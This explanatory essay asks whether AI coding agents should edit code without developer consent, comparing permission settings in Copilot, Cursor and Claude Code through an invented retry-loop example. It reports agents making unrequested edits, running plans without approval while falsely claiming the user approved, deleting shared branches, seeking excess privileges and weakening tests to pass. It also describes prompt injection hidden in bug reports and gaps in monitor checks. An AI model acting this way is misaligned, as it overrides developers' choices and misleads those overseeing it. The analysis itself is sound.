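# Should AI coding assistants change source code without the developer's knowledge or consent?

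## How AI tools change source files, and what knowledge and consent mean here

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write or alter source code, the text files that make up a piece of software. Some assistants only offer to finish the line a developer is typing. Others take an instruction in plain English, read through a project, edit a dozen files, run the tests and send the result to the rest of the team. Along the way they may make changes that the developer did not ask for or does not notice. Whether they should depends partly on what counts as asking and noticing, which is hard to decide without knowing how a change gets into a project.

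### From suggestion to merged code

Most software projects keep their history with Git, a program that records successive versions of files. When a developer changes a file by hand and saves it, anyone who runs the program on that machine runs the new text, but the project's history does not change. UCSB Library's *Tracking Changes* (2025), a lesson for beginners, demonstrates this with a guacamole recipe. After the edit, Git lists the file as modified and adds the line "no changes added to commit". The lesson then advises looking at the diff, which shows exactly which lines a change adds and removes.

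The next step is the commit, which saves a state of the project in its history, with an author and a message. Git stores states rather than changes, according to its glossary, and works out the changes by comparing one state with another. A commit includes whatever text the developer has marked for inclusion, which Git users call staging, whether a person or a program typed it.

Commits sit on a branch, a separate line of development. To get them into the main version, the developer usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes that others can review first. *About pull requests*, by the code-hosting company GitHub, describes how colleagues read the diff line by line, comment on it, and run automated checks. Then someone merges the branch, and the change becomes part of the code that everyone else works from.

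AI tools add a stage before the edit, the suggestion, which is text on the screen that is not yet in the file. Microsoft has published two incompatible accounts of when a suggestion becomes an edit in its editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* says that an agent's edits are only proposals and that the editor does not save them until the developer accepts. The fuller guide *Review and revert agent changes* says that pending edits are already on disk, so a developer who runs the program or its tests is running the changed files. It also says that the Keep button only clears the "pending" mark, without staging or committing anything. A developer who had read only the tutorial could test changed code while believing it was untouched.

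### How far each tool goes alone

One can line the tools up by how far along this route a change travels before anybody has to look at it.

Inline completion is the most limited way these tools change source files. GitHub Copilot, the assistant in VS Code, shows dimmed text at the cursor as the developer types, but the text doesn't enter the file without a keystroke. According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Tab accepts the text, Escape dismisses it, and another shortcut accepts just the next word.

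A suggested next edit works the same way, but away from the cursor. When a developer adds a parameter to a function, Copilot may propose matching changes to the code that uses it, further down the file. An arrow in the margin marks the spot, and the developer presses Tab once to go there and again to accept. *Effortless adjustments with an adaptive paste* (Tran, 2025) introduces a Visual Studio feature, adaptive paste, in which Copilot offers to fit pasted code to the file and shows a diff first.

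With chat edits, the developer describes a change in words and gets back altered text in one or more files. Visual Studio shows the names of files with proposed changes in bold. Since version 18.6, Visual Studio 2026 has also offered a single tab that shows all the diffs, where the developer can accept or undo changes file by file, or all at once with a single click, however many there are.

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by itself in several steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. Developers tend to review an agent's changes after it has made them. JetBrains' *Diffs and review* (2025) explains that Junie, the company's agent for its own editors, lists every changed and added file once the task is done, and the developer can then choose which to revert. VS Code keeps a similar list, but Microsoft warns that it covers only the edits an agent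 makes with supported editing tools, so changes made by running a terminal command or a script do not appear. An agent that runs a formatting program from the command line could therefore alter every line of a file without any of those changes appearing in the list.

Some agents do the whole job away from the developer's machine. Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub, where it creates the branch, writes the commit messages and pushes the commits, so the change is in the project's history (on a side branch) before any person has read it. Until March 2026, using it also meant opening a pull request. *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that the agent can now stop at the branch, which lets the developer read the full diff before deciding whether to open a pull request. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* also describes automations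 that start the agent on a schedule, or whenever someone files an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a request. The person who set up the automation asked for a certain kind of change, but perhaps nobody asked for the specific change the agent makes.

How much a developer sees also depends on a tool's default settings, which apply until the user changes them. According to Microsoft's *AI settings reference*, next edit suggestions in VS Code are opt-out, meaning they are on until the user turns them off. Two other features are opt-in, meaning they are off until the user turns them on. One automatically accepts an agent's pending edits after a delay, and the other shows a summary of file changes at the end of each chat request.

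### Knowledge and consent

A developer knows about an edit if they can say what changed without searching for it. They need not have seen the edit before the tool wrote it, or have read every line. Somebody who reads and understands "timeout raised from 5 to 30 seconds" in a closing summary knows about the timeout. Having a diff available but unopened is not enough. If it were, hardly any edit in a project that uses Git would count as hidden, because one command can show nearly every change. The same applies to the record a cloud agent leaves. GitHub argues that working on its site "adds transparency", because every step ends up in a commit and in logs, whereas the decisions in a local session are lost unless someone commits them. This is a fair point about what a developer can find out later, but it doesn't show that the developer knows about the change now.

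Consent can be narrow or broad, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers most of the range. The narrowest kind covers a single edit. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most edits and shows a permission prompt, which the developer must answer before the tool edits a file or runs a command. Consent can also cover a task, when the agent writes a plan and the developer approves it. According to Anthropic's description of the menu, the developer also chooses at that point whether to keep approving edits one by one. The broadest kind is a standing permission, which is consent given once, in advance, to a whole class of actions. One Claude Code mode lets the agent create and edit files in the project folder without asking, for people who would rather read the diff afterwards. Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user,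 approves or blocks most actions.

Broader consent leaves more room for doubt about what it covers. Cursor, an AI code editor, has an "Auto-Run" setting with an option called "Ask Every Time". In the forum thread *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, the user Akrm_Al-Hakimi reported that the agent wrote to files anyway after they chose that option. Cursor's team first replied that the setting governs only terminal commands and calls to outside tools. The user then posted the setting's own description, which includes "file writes", and the team conceded that the expectation was "completely valid". Yet in another thread on the same forum, *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, someone replied that with Auto-Run off, the agent should ask before applying changes. The people answering questions about the setting disagree on what it covers, so it is hard to say what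 a user who chose it has agreed to.

Knowledge and consent also come apart from each other. Cursor supplies three of the four cases below.

| | The developer agreed to the edit | The developer did not agree to the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows what changed | A completion that the developer reads and accepts with Tab | An edit that Cursor writes despite "Ask Every Time" and then displays as a diff, which the developer reads |
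| The developer does not know what changed | Edits within an agreed task that a display bug keeps out of sight | Edits that Cursor wrote to Akrm_Al-Hakimi's files with no question and no diff |

The thread *Cursor's Agent automatic apply changes to my files* gives an example of changes that a developer agreed to but did not see. When the agent changed several files or functions, the editor showed only the first diff and the rest were, in the words of one reply, "applied silently". The developer had consented to the task as a whole by asking for the work. The same reply suggested running `git diff` after every agent run, but developers should not have to search for changes to know about them. Threads like these are good evidence that such cases occur, but they don't show how often.

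A developer can see an edit without ever agreeing to it. This can happen under what Cursor's team described as the normal design, in which the agent edits the file directly and the green and red highlighting follows. Leaving a visible edit alone doesn't seem enough to count as agreement. On Google's forum for its agent editor Antigravity, ivan_terrible asked in *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view* how accepting a change differed from ignoring it, given that the text was already in the file and would go into the next commit either way. In VS Code, staging a file automatically marks its pending edits as kept, so the editor can treat an edit as accepted when the developer has only prepared a commit, perhaps with something else in mind.

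### The retry loop

The rest of this discussion uses one invented example. A program fetches data from a server that normally responds within a second. When an attempt fails, the program waits ten seconds and tries again, up to five times. The developer tells an agent, "The retry loop in fetch.py is slow. Fix it." The agent reports that it has fixed the loop. Its diff follows, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added line.

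```diff
fetch.py
+import random
 import time
 import requests
+from loguru import logger

 def fetch(url):
     for attempt in range(5):
         try:
-            return requests.get(url, timeout=5)
+            return requests.get(url, timeout=30)
         except requests.RequestException:
-            time.sleep(10)
+            logger.warning("retrying {}", url)
+            time.sleep(random.uniform(0, 2 ** attempt))
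-    raise RuntimeError('no answer from ' + url)
+    raise RuntimeError("no answer from " + url)

requirements.txt
 requests
+loguru
```

The developer requested the new `time.sleep` line. Instead of a fixed ten seconds, the program now waits a random time of up to 1 second after the first failure, then up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds after the next four. The instruction does not mention `import random`, but the new line needs it to run.

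The remaining edits are unrequested changes, meaning edits that the developer's instruction neither mentions nor requires. The agent reformatted the file, replacing single quotation marks with double ones, including on another sixty lines omitted here. This doesn't change what the program does, but it makes the diff much longer and the other edits easier to miss. The agent also added loguru, a library for writing log messages, which the project must now install and keep up to date. Finally, it raised the timeout, which is how long the program waits for an unresponsive server before giving up on an attempt, from 5 seconds to 30.

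The timeout change is harder to judge. With a server that never responds, the old code took 75 seconds to give up, made up of five 5-second attempts and five 10-second waits. The new waits alone would cut that to at most 56 seconds, but adding the longer timeout raises it to at least 150. The agent has made the loop slower when the server doesn't respond, which is when the loop matters most. A developer who tests it against a server that refuses connections immediately will see only the improvement. The edit could still be reasonable. If the server normally took eight seconds to respond, the 5-second timeout would be causing the retries, and raising it would fix the underlying problem. Whether an edit is needed can depend on facts that are missing from the instruction and that the agent may have guessed.

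There are three views on what the agent owed the developer before or after making these edits. The first is that a tool should show every change and have the developer accept it before writing it to the file. The second is that a developer who agrees to the task has agreed to the edits an agent makes in carrying it out, and can check the result afterwards. The third is that routine edits, such as those to the quotation marks, need no notice as long as the tool points out any edit that changes what the program does.

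## The view that every change should be shown and accepted before it is written

Under this view, an AI coding tool may propose any edit but may write it to the developer's files only after the developer has seen and accepted it. For example, an agent could suggest a 30-second timeout for the retry loop in `fetch.py`, but someone who holds this view would object to finding the new timeout already in the file.

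Developers who work this way often say they do so because they are responsible for the code. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers using coding agents and surveyed another 99. One respondent gave this reason for reviewing whatever the agent generates: "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes another developer who still reviews every line and carries "the responsibility for how it runs in production". If the program fails, colleagues and customers will turn to the developer, and it seems unfair to blame developers for an edit they had no chance to refuse.

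That argument isn't enough by itself, since managers often answer for work they haven't read. But a manager can also hold the employee accountable, whereas nobody can hold a coding agent accountable, so the developer alone is responsible.

A change is also easiest to judge when the tool makes it, because the developer remembers the request, the diff is short, and no other code relies on the new lines yet. *Read Less, Steer More* (ezyang, 2026), a blog post about coaching junior programmers, points out that "no one complains about having to read code they just wrote". It argues that the more closely a developer directs the agent, the more its code reads like their own. This is a working programmer's advice rather than a measurement, but it fits the common experience of returning to a change a week later and having to reconstruct what it was for.

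Refusing an edit should also be no harder than accepting it. The user who started the Cursor forum thread *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review* had felt safe letting the agent work because they were "always one click away from approving or discarding a proposed change". In another thread, *Code review specific to the agent thread*, bernatfortet complained that a review screen with files missing "nudges people to blindly accept code". When a tool writes first, a busy or distracted developer ends up accepting the edits they ignore, whereas ignored edits never reach the file if the tool asks first.

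Finally, a developer who hasn't seen an edit no longer knows how the program works. One developer whom Huang and colleagues observed disliked an agent changing things "without me actually understanding what's going on". Another, whose agent changed a file while he was editing it, said, "well, that's not nice". addyo, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, calls the accumulated loss of understanding "comprehension debt".

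Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence on this last point in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that proposed edits as diffs, which the students could accept or reject. The other group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the code themselves. The agent group did better on the task but much worse on questions about their own code. Within the agent group, students who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on those questions, against 62% for students who let edits through by sending the next prompt. Those averages come from only seven and six students respectively, and the file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a quiz beforehand. Even these reviewers understood their code less well than the average student in the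 chatbot group. Reviewing each edit may preserve some understanding, but much less than writing the code does.

### Shneiderman and Maes

The argument is older than AI coding tools. At two conferences in 1997, Ben Shneiderman, head of the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory, debated Pattie Maes, leader of the Software Agents Group at MIT's Media Laboratory. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts from the debates.

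Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems in which the user points at something visible, acts on it in small reversible steps and sees the result at once. His example was FilmFinder, which showed films as dots on a chart. The user dragged sliders for length or popularity, and the chart changed within a tenth of a second. He argued that people who can see the whole picture and act on it themselves feel in control, and "therefore they can be responsible for the decisions they make".

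He favoured any automation that made people more productive while preserving "their sense of control and their responsibility, responsibility, responsibility". He thought it was fine for a car engine to adjust itself to the temperature without telling the driver, because the key and the pedal still do what the driver expects. But he worried about unpredictability. He said that when operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms can't tell what an automatic system will do, they switch it off, even if it would have helped.

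Maes wanted software agents that learn a person's habits and act on their behalf. She argued that files on a computer were no longer always where their owners had put them, and that people had more and more to keep track of. Past a certain workload, she argued, a person has to delegate, however good the interface is. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't fix it herself. She would hand it to a mechanic and not ask how the repair was done, provided that the result was "more-or-less satisfactory". She accepted that she would never learn about cars, and said she would rather learn about other things.

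Maes required, though, that users understand what the agent did, be able to bypass it, and "never feel out of control". She also agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she thought a person could still answer for software after delegating a task to it. Responsibility alone therefore doesn't decide whether developers must approve every change.

Maes and Shneiderman were not discussing source code, but the limits Maes set on her own case tend to favour Shneiderman here. She said he worked on well-structured problems with professional users, whereas she was thinking of untrained people facing the web. She had also concentrated on tasks where an error does little harm, such as recommending a dull web page. A developer is a professional working on highly structured text, and a wrong timeout can do a lot of harm. Developers are also more like the mechanic than the car's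 owner, because understanding the code is their job.

Her point about workload has become stronger, however. And some people who ask an agent for a program never intend to read the code. For them, source code is part of the system's internal workings, which Shneiderman himself allowed software to adapt unseen. The view that every edit needs approval is more convincing for people who work on the code than for those who only want the program.

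### A previewed edit, step by step

Suppose the developer with the slow retry loop has turned on a setting that makes the agent ask before writing anything, and then sends the same request as before. The agent reads the project and works out its edits, but keeps them separate from the project's files.

Next, the tool shows the proposed diff. Cline, another coding agent, by default opens a side-by-side comparison for each file it modifies, according to its *Background Edit*, which also describes an experimental option to write straight to the files. The tool has to show the diff before it asks for approval. Kilo Code's *We are so back* says that a rewritten version of the company's coding tool at first showed diffs only after the user had approved the changes. Users objected, and the company has since put some diffs into the permission prompt, though it describes the full workflow as unfinished.

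The developer then decides on each part. In Visual Studio, as Microsoft explains, a user can accept or undo a single block of the diff as well as a whole file. For the retry loop, the decisions might go like this:

- The developer keeps the new `time.sleep` line and the `import random` that goes with it.
- The timeout goes from 5 to 30 seconds in answer to a complaint about slowness. The developer would probably refuse this or ask why. If the agent explained that the server normally takes eight seconds to respond, the developer might let it through. If not, refusing it keeps the program from waiting even longer on a dead server than it did before.
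- The loguru library is a new dependency for the sake of one log message. Two of the developers whom Huang and colleagues observed rejected libraries that their agents tried to install, and this developer would have good reason to do the same.
- A careful developer would refuse the new quotation marks for now, and perhaps ask for the reformatting separately.

Refusing only part of a change has its own risks. The loguru edit consists of an import, a line in `requirements.txt` and the call to `logger.warning`. If the developer refuses the first two but overlooks the third, the program runs normally until an attempt fails, then crashes because `logger` isn't defined. The call is also directly above the new `time.sleep` line, so a tool that groups neighbouring lines will offer the two as one block. To keep one without the other, the developer has to edit the block by hand or send the proposal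 back.

Once the developer has decided, the tool writes only the accepted changes, leaving out any the developer rejected or didn't answer. Finally, the developer runs the program and records the result in a commit, but an ordinary commit doesn't show who reviewed which lines or what the developer rejected.

Current tools only partly support showing and accepting each change before it is written. VS Code has a setting that requires confirmation before an agent saves an edit to files whose names match a pattern, such as `.env` files, which often contain passwords. Microsoft warns that an earlier blanket approval can override this setting, and that it doesn't stop every write made through terminal commands.

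Some developers conclude that they don't need the tool to ask before writing. In *Feature request*, on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for the company's coding agent, Codex, to write only accepted blocks "to the real files". The user later withdrew the request after finding that they could let Codex edit the file directly, then open the Git diff and stage or revert each block. This gives the same control over each block, provided the developer always opens the diff and nothing runs the changed files before then.

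### Security guidance on automatic acceptance

That second condition matters most for security. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security, notes that many developers automatically approve their agents' edits. The agent then has the developer's full permissions and very little supervision. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a bug report. When the developer asks the agent to fix the bug, the agent may also follow the hidden instructions and make edits that serve the attacker.

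OWASP does not rule out accepting edits automatically, but it asks developers to weigh the risk, run agents in isolated environments, and not enable automatic acceptance on code they don't know or trust. It is stricter about files that run automatically when someone installs, builds or tests a program, because a bad edit there can do damage before anyone opens the diff. It says developers should explicitly review any AI-made change to those files and approve any change an agent makes to its own rules files, which steer all its later work.

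The OWASP guidance also says that agents "routinely touch files beyond the scope of the requested change", and that a reviewer who is looking for the requested change overlooks the rest. OWASP calls this the most common review failure with coding agents, though it gives no figures. In the retry-loop example, a developer who asked about `fetch.py` may never open `requirements.txt`. OWASP recommends reviewing every file individually and never approving a pull request based on its summary.

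For AI-generated code in general, however, OWASP requires approval before merging, which is later than this view demands. It also wants each change to have a named human owner and a record of the approver, the tool and the model version. A team could meet those requirements while letting agents write freely to a side branch. OWASP therefore supports asking before a write mainly where the write can take effect immediately, and careful review before the merge in other cases.

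### Forty files at once

The most practical objection to this view is that nobody can read everything a busy agent writes. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examines a project in which exhaustive review of the source code "was not a realistic form of oversight". It also cites a developer whose commits had grown from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading that much would fill a forty-hour week at 250 to 500 lines an hour. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review faster than people can, and that mandatory human review has become hard to defend for most changes.

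Even if agents review code better than people, part of the case for approval still stands. A second agent may catch the timeout, but the developer is still responsible for it and won't know about it unless the second agent's report mentions it.

Supporters can also reply that developers choose how much to request at once. Of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed, nine carefully reviewed every change their agents made. They kept this manageable by working in small pieces. The participants typically had the agent do about two steps per prompt, and the two with plans of 70 steps or more never had it do more than six at a time. But these were single 45-minute sessions in the second half of 2025, and the nine were all working within their own expertise. The study shows that full review is workable for one task at a time, but it doesn't show that anybody could keep it up for 20,000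 lines a week.

Another reply is to review a plan first. ezyang recommends this when the task is unclear, because the plan is shorter than the code. It would catch a misunderstanding early, but a plan to "shorten the waits between retries" wouldn't mention changes to quotation marks or a logging library. A developer who approves the plan and then lets the edits through without reading them has agreed to the task but not to each change, which this view requires. ezyang thinks it is better to run modern agents with automatic acceptance on, and recommends reading every edit mainly as training for beginners.

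The view is hardest to defend for mechanical changes. If an agent renames a function across forty files, the developer learns nothing new from reading the fortieth replacement. Approving the pattern once and having the tool show any edit that departs from it would be more sensible. This keeps most of what the view is meant to protect, but gives up the claim that a developer must accept every change separately.

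### What a diff leaves out

A developer can read every line of a diff and still not know what the program will do. The timeout edit shows a 5 becoming a 30, but not that the loop makes five attempts, so the worst case grows by 125 seconds, or how long the server usually takes to respond. addyo describes code that "looks right in review but breaks three commits later", when somebody changes a neighbouring part of the system.

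Developers usually check a change by running the program as well as reading the diff. Of the nine developers in Huang and colleagues' study who read diffs, seven also checked the result by using the program or running commands. Requiring approval before an edit is written to disk makes it harder to test, because the program can't run an edit that is only proposed. An agent can avoid this problem by working in a separate copy of the project, running the tests there and showing the results beside the diff. The developer's own files would still change only after the developer accepts the edit.

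Test results need checking too, because an agent can get a test suite to pass by deleting a failing test or weakening what it checks. OWASP warns that tests give "no independent assurance" when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. For the retry loop, a useful test would simulate a server that never responds and measure how long the program takes to stop retrying.

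## The view that agreeing to the task is agreeing to the edits

People who hold this view think that once a developer gives an agent a task, the agent needs no further consent for the edits it makes to complete it. A developer who tells an agent to fix a slow retry loop, for example, has chosen the goal and left the method to the agent, and can judge the result when the work is done.

No instruction lists every step. The request to fix the loop, for example, didn't mention the import that the new waiting line needs. A developer who had to name every such line would be writing the program and wouldn't need an agent. Likewise, Maes's mechanic wouldn't phone the car's owner before loosening each bolt.

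Constant questions also defeat the purpose of delegating. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* concedes that the tool's original settings, which asked before every file write and command, meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Many developers reacted by switching the questions off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If people respond to questions this way, the practical alternative to broad consent may be no oversight, rather than careful approval of each edit. Anthropic is defending its own product here, but the figures describe what users did rather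 than what they said they preferred.

Developers do push back when a question is worth answering. The same announcement reports that users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so few deserve a refusal, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one. Still, a plan shows whether the agent has understood the task, which a single edit often doesn't.

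The last argument for this view is that developers should review the finished result. An agent may write a line, run the tests, delete the line and try something else. Someone approving each edit would have to review these false starts, which the final diff leaves out. The developer can also run a finished change. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, then hand engineers finished pull requests to review. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning. Neither arrangement would work if the agents stopped to ask about every file.

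### The permission settings in order

Depending on its settings, Claude Code asks the developer about nearly everything, almost nothing, or something in between. The table shows how each setting handles two steps from the retry-loop example, assuming the developer has written no extra rules.

| Setting | Editing `fetch.py` | Running a command to install loguru |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks first | Asks first |
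| Accept edits | Writes without asking | Asks first |
| Plan | Waits until the developer approves a plan | Depends on the setting chosen when approving the plan |
| Auto mode | Writes without asking | A second AI model decides |
| Bypass permissions | Writes without asking | Runs without asking |

Anthropic's "Accept edits" mode lets the agent write to files without asking, and also move, copy and delete files in the project folder with shell commands such as `mv` and `rm`. Other commands still bring up a permission prompt.

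In plan mode, the developer can edit the agent's plan before approving it. The first option on the approval menu normally starts the work in auto mode, so one keypress approves the plan and stops most later questions. If the developer started a terminal session with the bypass setting available, the agent can edit files even in plan mode, before anyone approves the plan. In October 2026 Anthropic added a one-time note warning users about this.

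In auto mode, a second AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, and blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond the request. It doesn't review ordinary edits inside the project folder, which go through just as they do in accept edits mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these edits skip the check to save time and because developers can review them through version control. The new quotation marks, the longer timeout and the extra line in `requirements.txt` would therefore reach the files without a person or the second model looking at them first.

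Bypass permissions mode removes nearly all the checks, leaving a few for extreme cases such as deleting the developer's home folder. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only in isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can't reach the developer's real files.

GitHub Copilot in VS Code treats edits similarly but handles commands differently. As of August 2026, Microsoft listed no files whose edits need approval by default, so the agent edits without asking first. New sessions start with "Default Approvals", which lets the agent run some terminal commands without asking, but not riskier ones such as `rm` and `curl`. When the editor asks about a command, it shows an AI-generated risk rating, and the user decides. VS Code also has "Assisted permissions", in which an AI model reviews each action and asks the user only about those it doesn't approve. The stable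 version of the editor hides that option from the menu by default.

Other coding tools offer similar settings. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode, and Cursor has a setting that controls whether the agent may move from planning to editing without asking.

### How auto mode became the default

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and command. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an opt-in research preview in the week of 23 to 27 March 2026. It was available first to Team plan customers, then to Enterprise and API users. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced it for the Pro plan, a subscription for individuals.

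On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers, and developers who reach the models through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, still had to turn it on, which gave administrators time to review the change. On 28 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code "on every plan and provider", though organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

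In scripted runs, nobody is there to answer a question. Anthropic made some of these runs start in auto mode too on 29 September, but reversed the change on 16 October. They now start in Manual mode, and an action that needs approval fails unless the developer has allowed it in advance.

Within about six months, Claude Code's default went from asking about every edit to asking about hardly any. People who had already picked a different mode kept it. Anthropic shows everyone else a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode. In the terminal, it appears once, at the top. A developer who missed the notice might type "Fix it" expecting Claude Code to ask before each edit, as it used to. They have agreed to the task, but they thought they would have another chance to say no, so their consent to the edits is less clear than supporters of this view assume.

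Anthropic supports the change partly by saying that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). This doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. Enterprise customers had to opt in, and so did Team customers until 14 August, a week after Anthropic published the figure. The people who benefit most from fewer questions already give agents a lot of work, and they would probably open more pull requests in any mode. Teams whose work divides into small, well-tested tasks may also find auto mode more suitable and produce more pull requests anyway.

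Anthropic doesn't say whom it compared these users with, or whether it measured the same people before and after they switched. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of value, since one large change can be split into three small ones. Team customers got the new default six weeks before Enterprise customers, so a better test would compare how much each group's output changed over those weeks. It should also count how many of the extra pull requests the teams merged and how many they later had to fix.

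### What agreement to a task covers

The mechanic example also shows this view's limits. A good mechanic doesn't phone the owner about bolts, but she does phone before replacing a part the owner never mentioned. Similarly, people who agree to a task are usually consenting to the steps they would expect, but not to additions they would want to hear about.

By that standard, the developer agreed to the new `time.sleep` line and its import, but not to the quotation mark changes, though few developers would mind those. The developer would probably want to hear about the added loguru library. They agreed to the timeout if the agent had found that the server was slow, but not if it was guessing.

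Anthropic applies a strict version of this standard to commands, telling the checking model to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may only have meant the copies on their own machine. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control, but auto mode stopped it. Both users had agreed to the task, but their agreement didn't extend to what the agent tried to do.

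The checking model also misjudges consent. It let through 17% of a small set of real actions that went too far, and in most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user agreed. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. People can make the same mistake with a vague instruction. Agreement to a task is hardest to interpret when the instruction is short, and agents are convenient largely because users can give them short instructions.

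This strict standard doesn't protect the source code itself, because the checking model skips ordinary edits. Suppose the developer adds, "Leave the timeout alone." Anthropic says the checking model blocks actions that cross a boundary the user has stated, but an edit to `fetch.py` never reaches it, so the developer has to rely on the agent following the instruction. The checking model can also lose a stated boundary when Claude Code compresses a long conversation. Deny rules are firmer, because the program enforces them in every mode, but they block a tool or command rather than a change to one number.

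Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, the equivalent of the mechanic's phone call, unless the user's prompt or a saved set of instructions calls for them. An agent that doesn't know why the loop is slow could ask about the server. If it raises the timeout without asking, it has decided for itself what the developer meant. A developer who wants to delegate but still be asked about real uncertainties should say so in the request.

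### Plans that ran without approval

Approving a plan should be the clearest way to agree to a task, because the developer has seen roughly what will happen. This works only if the tool waits for the developer's answer, and several threads on Cursor's forum describe cases where it didn't.

In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a reply confirms a bug in which Cursor went straight from planning to implementation. The AI also falsely claimed that the user had written "Implement the plan as specified". The person replying called this "especially concerning" and promised to pass it to the engineers. Another reply, in *Plan mode triggers code changes*, says planning mode sometimes doesn't stay within its limits, a known issue that is more likely in long conversations.

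An assistant can also misread an ambiguous request. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing; user meant "update plan" not "execute"*, the user wanted a revised plan, but Cursor carried out the existing one. The most serious complaint, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, reports deleted files and almost 50 unwanted new ones. Cursor wrote much of this account of its own behaviour at the user's request, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

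These threads don't show how common the fault is, but the invented instruction is a particular problem for this view. A false approval lets through only one edit if the tool asks about each, but it lets through every later edit if approving a plan covers them all. The conversation then seems to show that the developer agreed. It is safer for the program to record approval only when the user presses a key or clicks a button, and never to rely on the agent's account of what the user wanted. Claude Code applies part of this principle. Its checking model ignores the agent's own messages, so the agent can't use them to argue that the user has already said yes.

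### Reviewing the result and undoing mistakes

Reviewing the finished result protects a project only if the review happens before the changes are merged. By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, or from approving its own. But the agent can bypass the pull request by pushing directly to the main branch. Anthropic originally listed this as a blocked action, but according to its current documentation, auto mode allows it by default. A team can guard against this with branch protection (a server setting that rejects direct pushes) or with a rule that makes Claude Code ask before it pushes.

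This view depends on developers being able to undo the bad edits they find. They can do that mainly through version control or the tool's own checkpoints, which are saved copies of files from earlier in a session. VS Code has checkpoints on by default. Claude Code creates one before each prompt, and its `/rewind` command can restore the files, the conversation or both.

Suppose the developer spent the morning editing `fetch.py` without committing, then asked the agent to fix the loop. The agent edits the file and runs a formatter that changes twenty others. Using Git to return `fetch.py` to the last commit would erase the morning's work along with the agent's edits. Claude Code's `/rewind` can restore the file to its state just before the request, but it won't restore the twenty reformatted files, because it tracks only edits made with Claude Code's own editing tools and a shell command changed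 those files. Git can restore them, provided they contained no uncommitted work.

Checkpoints have other gaps. They usually miss edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job), and they skip files that are links to other files. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and normally deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Since 22 October, `/rewind` no longer restores edits made with `sed -i`, a command that rewrites text in a file, because Anthropic now treats them like edits made by any other shell command.

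The accept-edits setting makes this riskier because it lets the agent run both `sed` and `rm` inside the project folder without asking. If the agent deletes a file that the developer never committed, neither `/rewind` nor Git can restore it. Auto mode is stricter and by default blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also blocks Git commands that would discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, but not when the developer types them to clean up after the agent.

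The simplest precaution is to commit before handing over the task. Git then has the developer's own work, and the diff shows only what has changed since. This doesn't cover files that Git is set to ignore, which often include the `.env` files where projects keep passwords. It also can't undo effects outside the files, such as sent emails or deleted database rows. For those, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when the change affects important production systems.

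Somebody also has to notice a change before undoing it. If the developer misses the new timeout, the first sign of trouble may be a server failure two months later. By then Claude Code will normally have deleted the session's snapshots, and someone will have to find the edit among all the changed quotation marks in Git's history.

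## The view that routine edits need no notice

Under this view, the agent in the retry-loop example could switch the quotation marks without notice, but it would have to mention the 30-second timeout, because the timeout changes what the program does.

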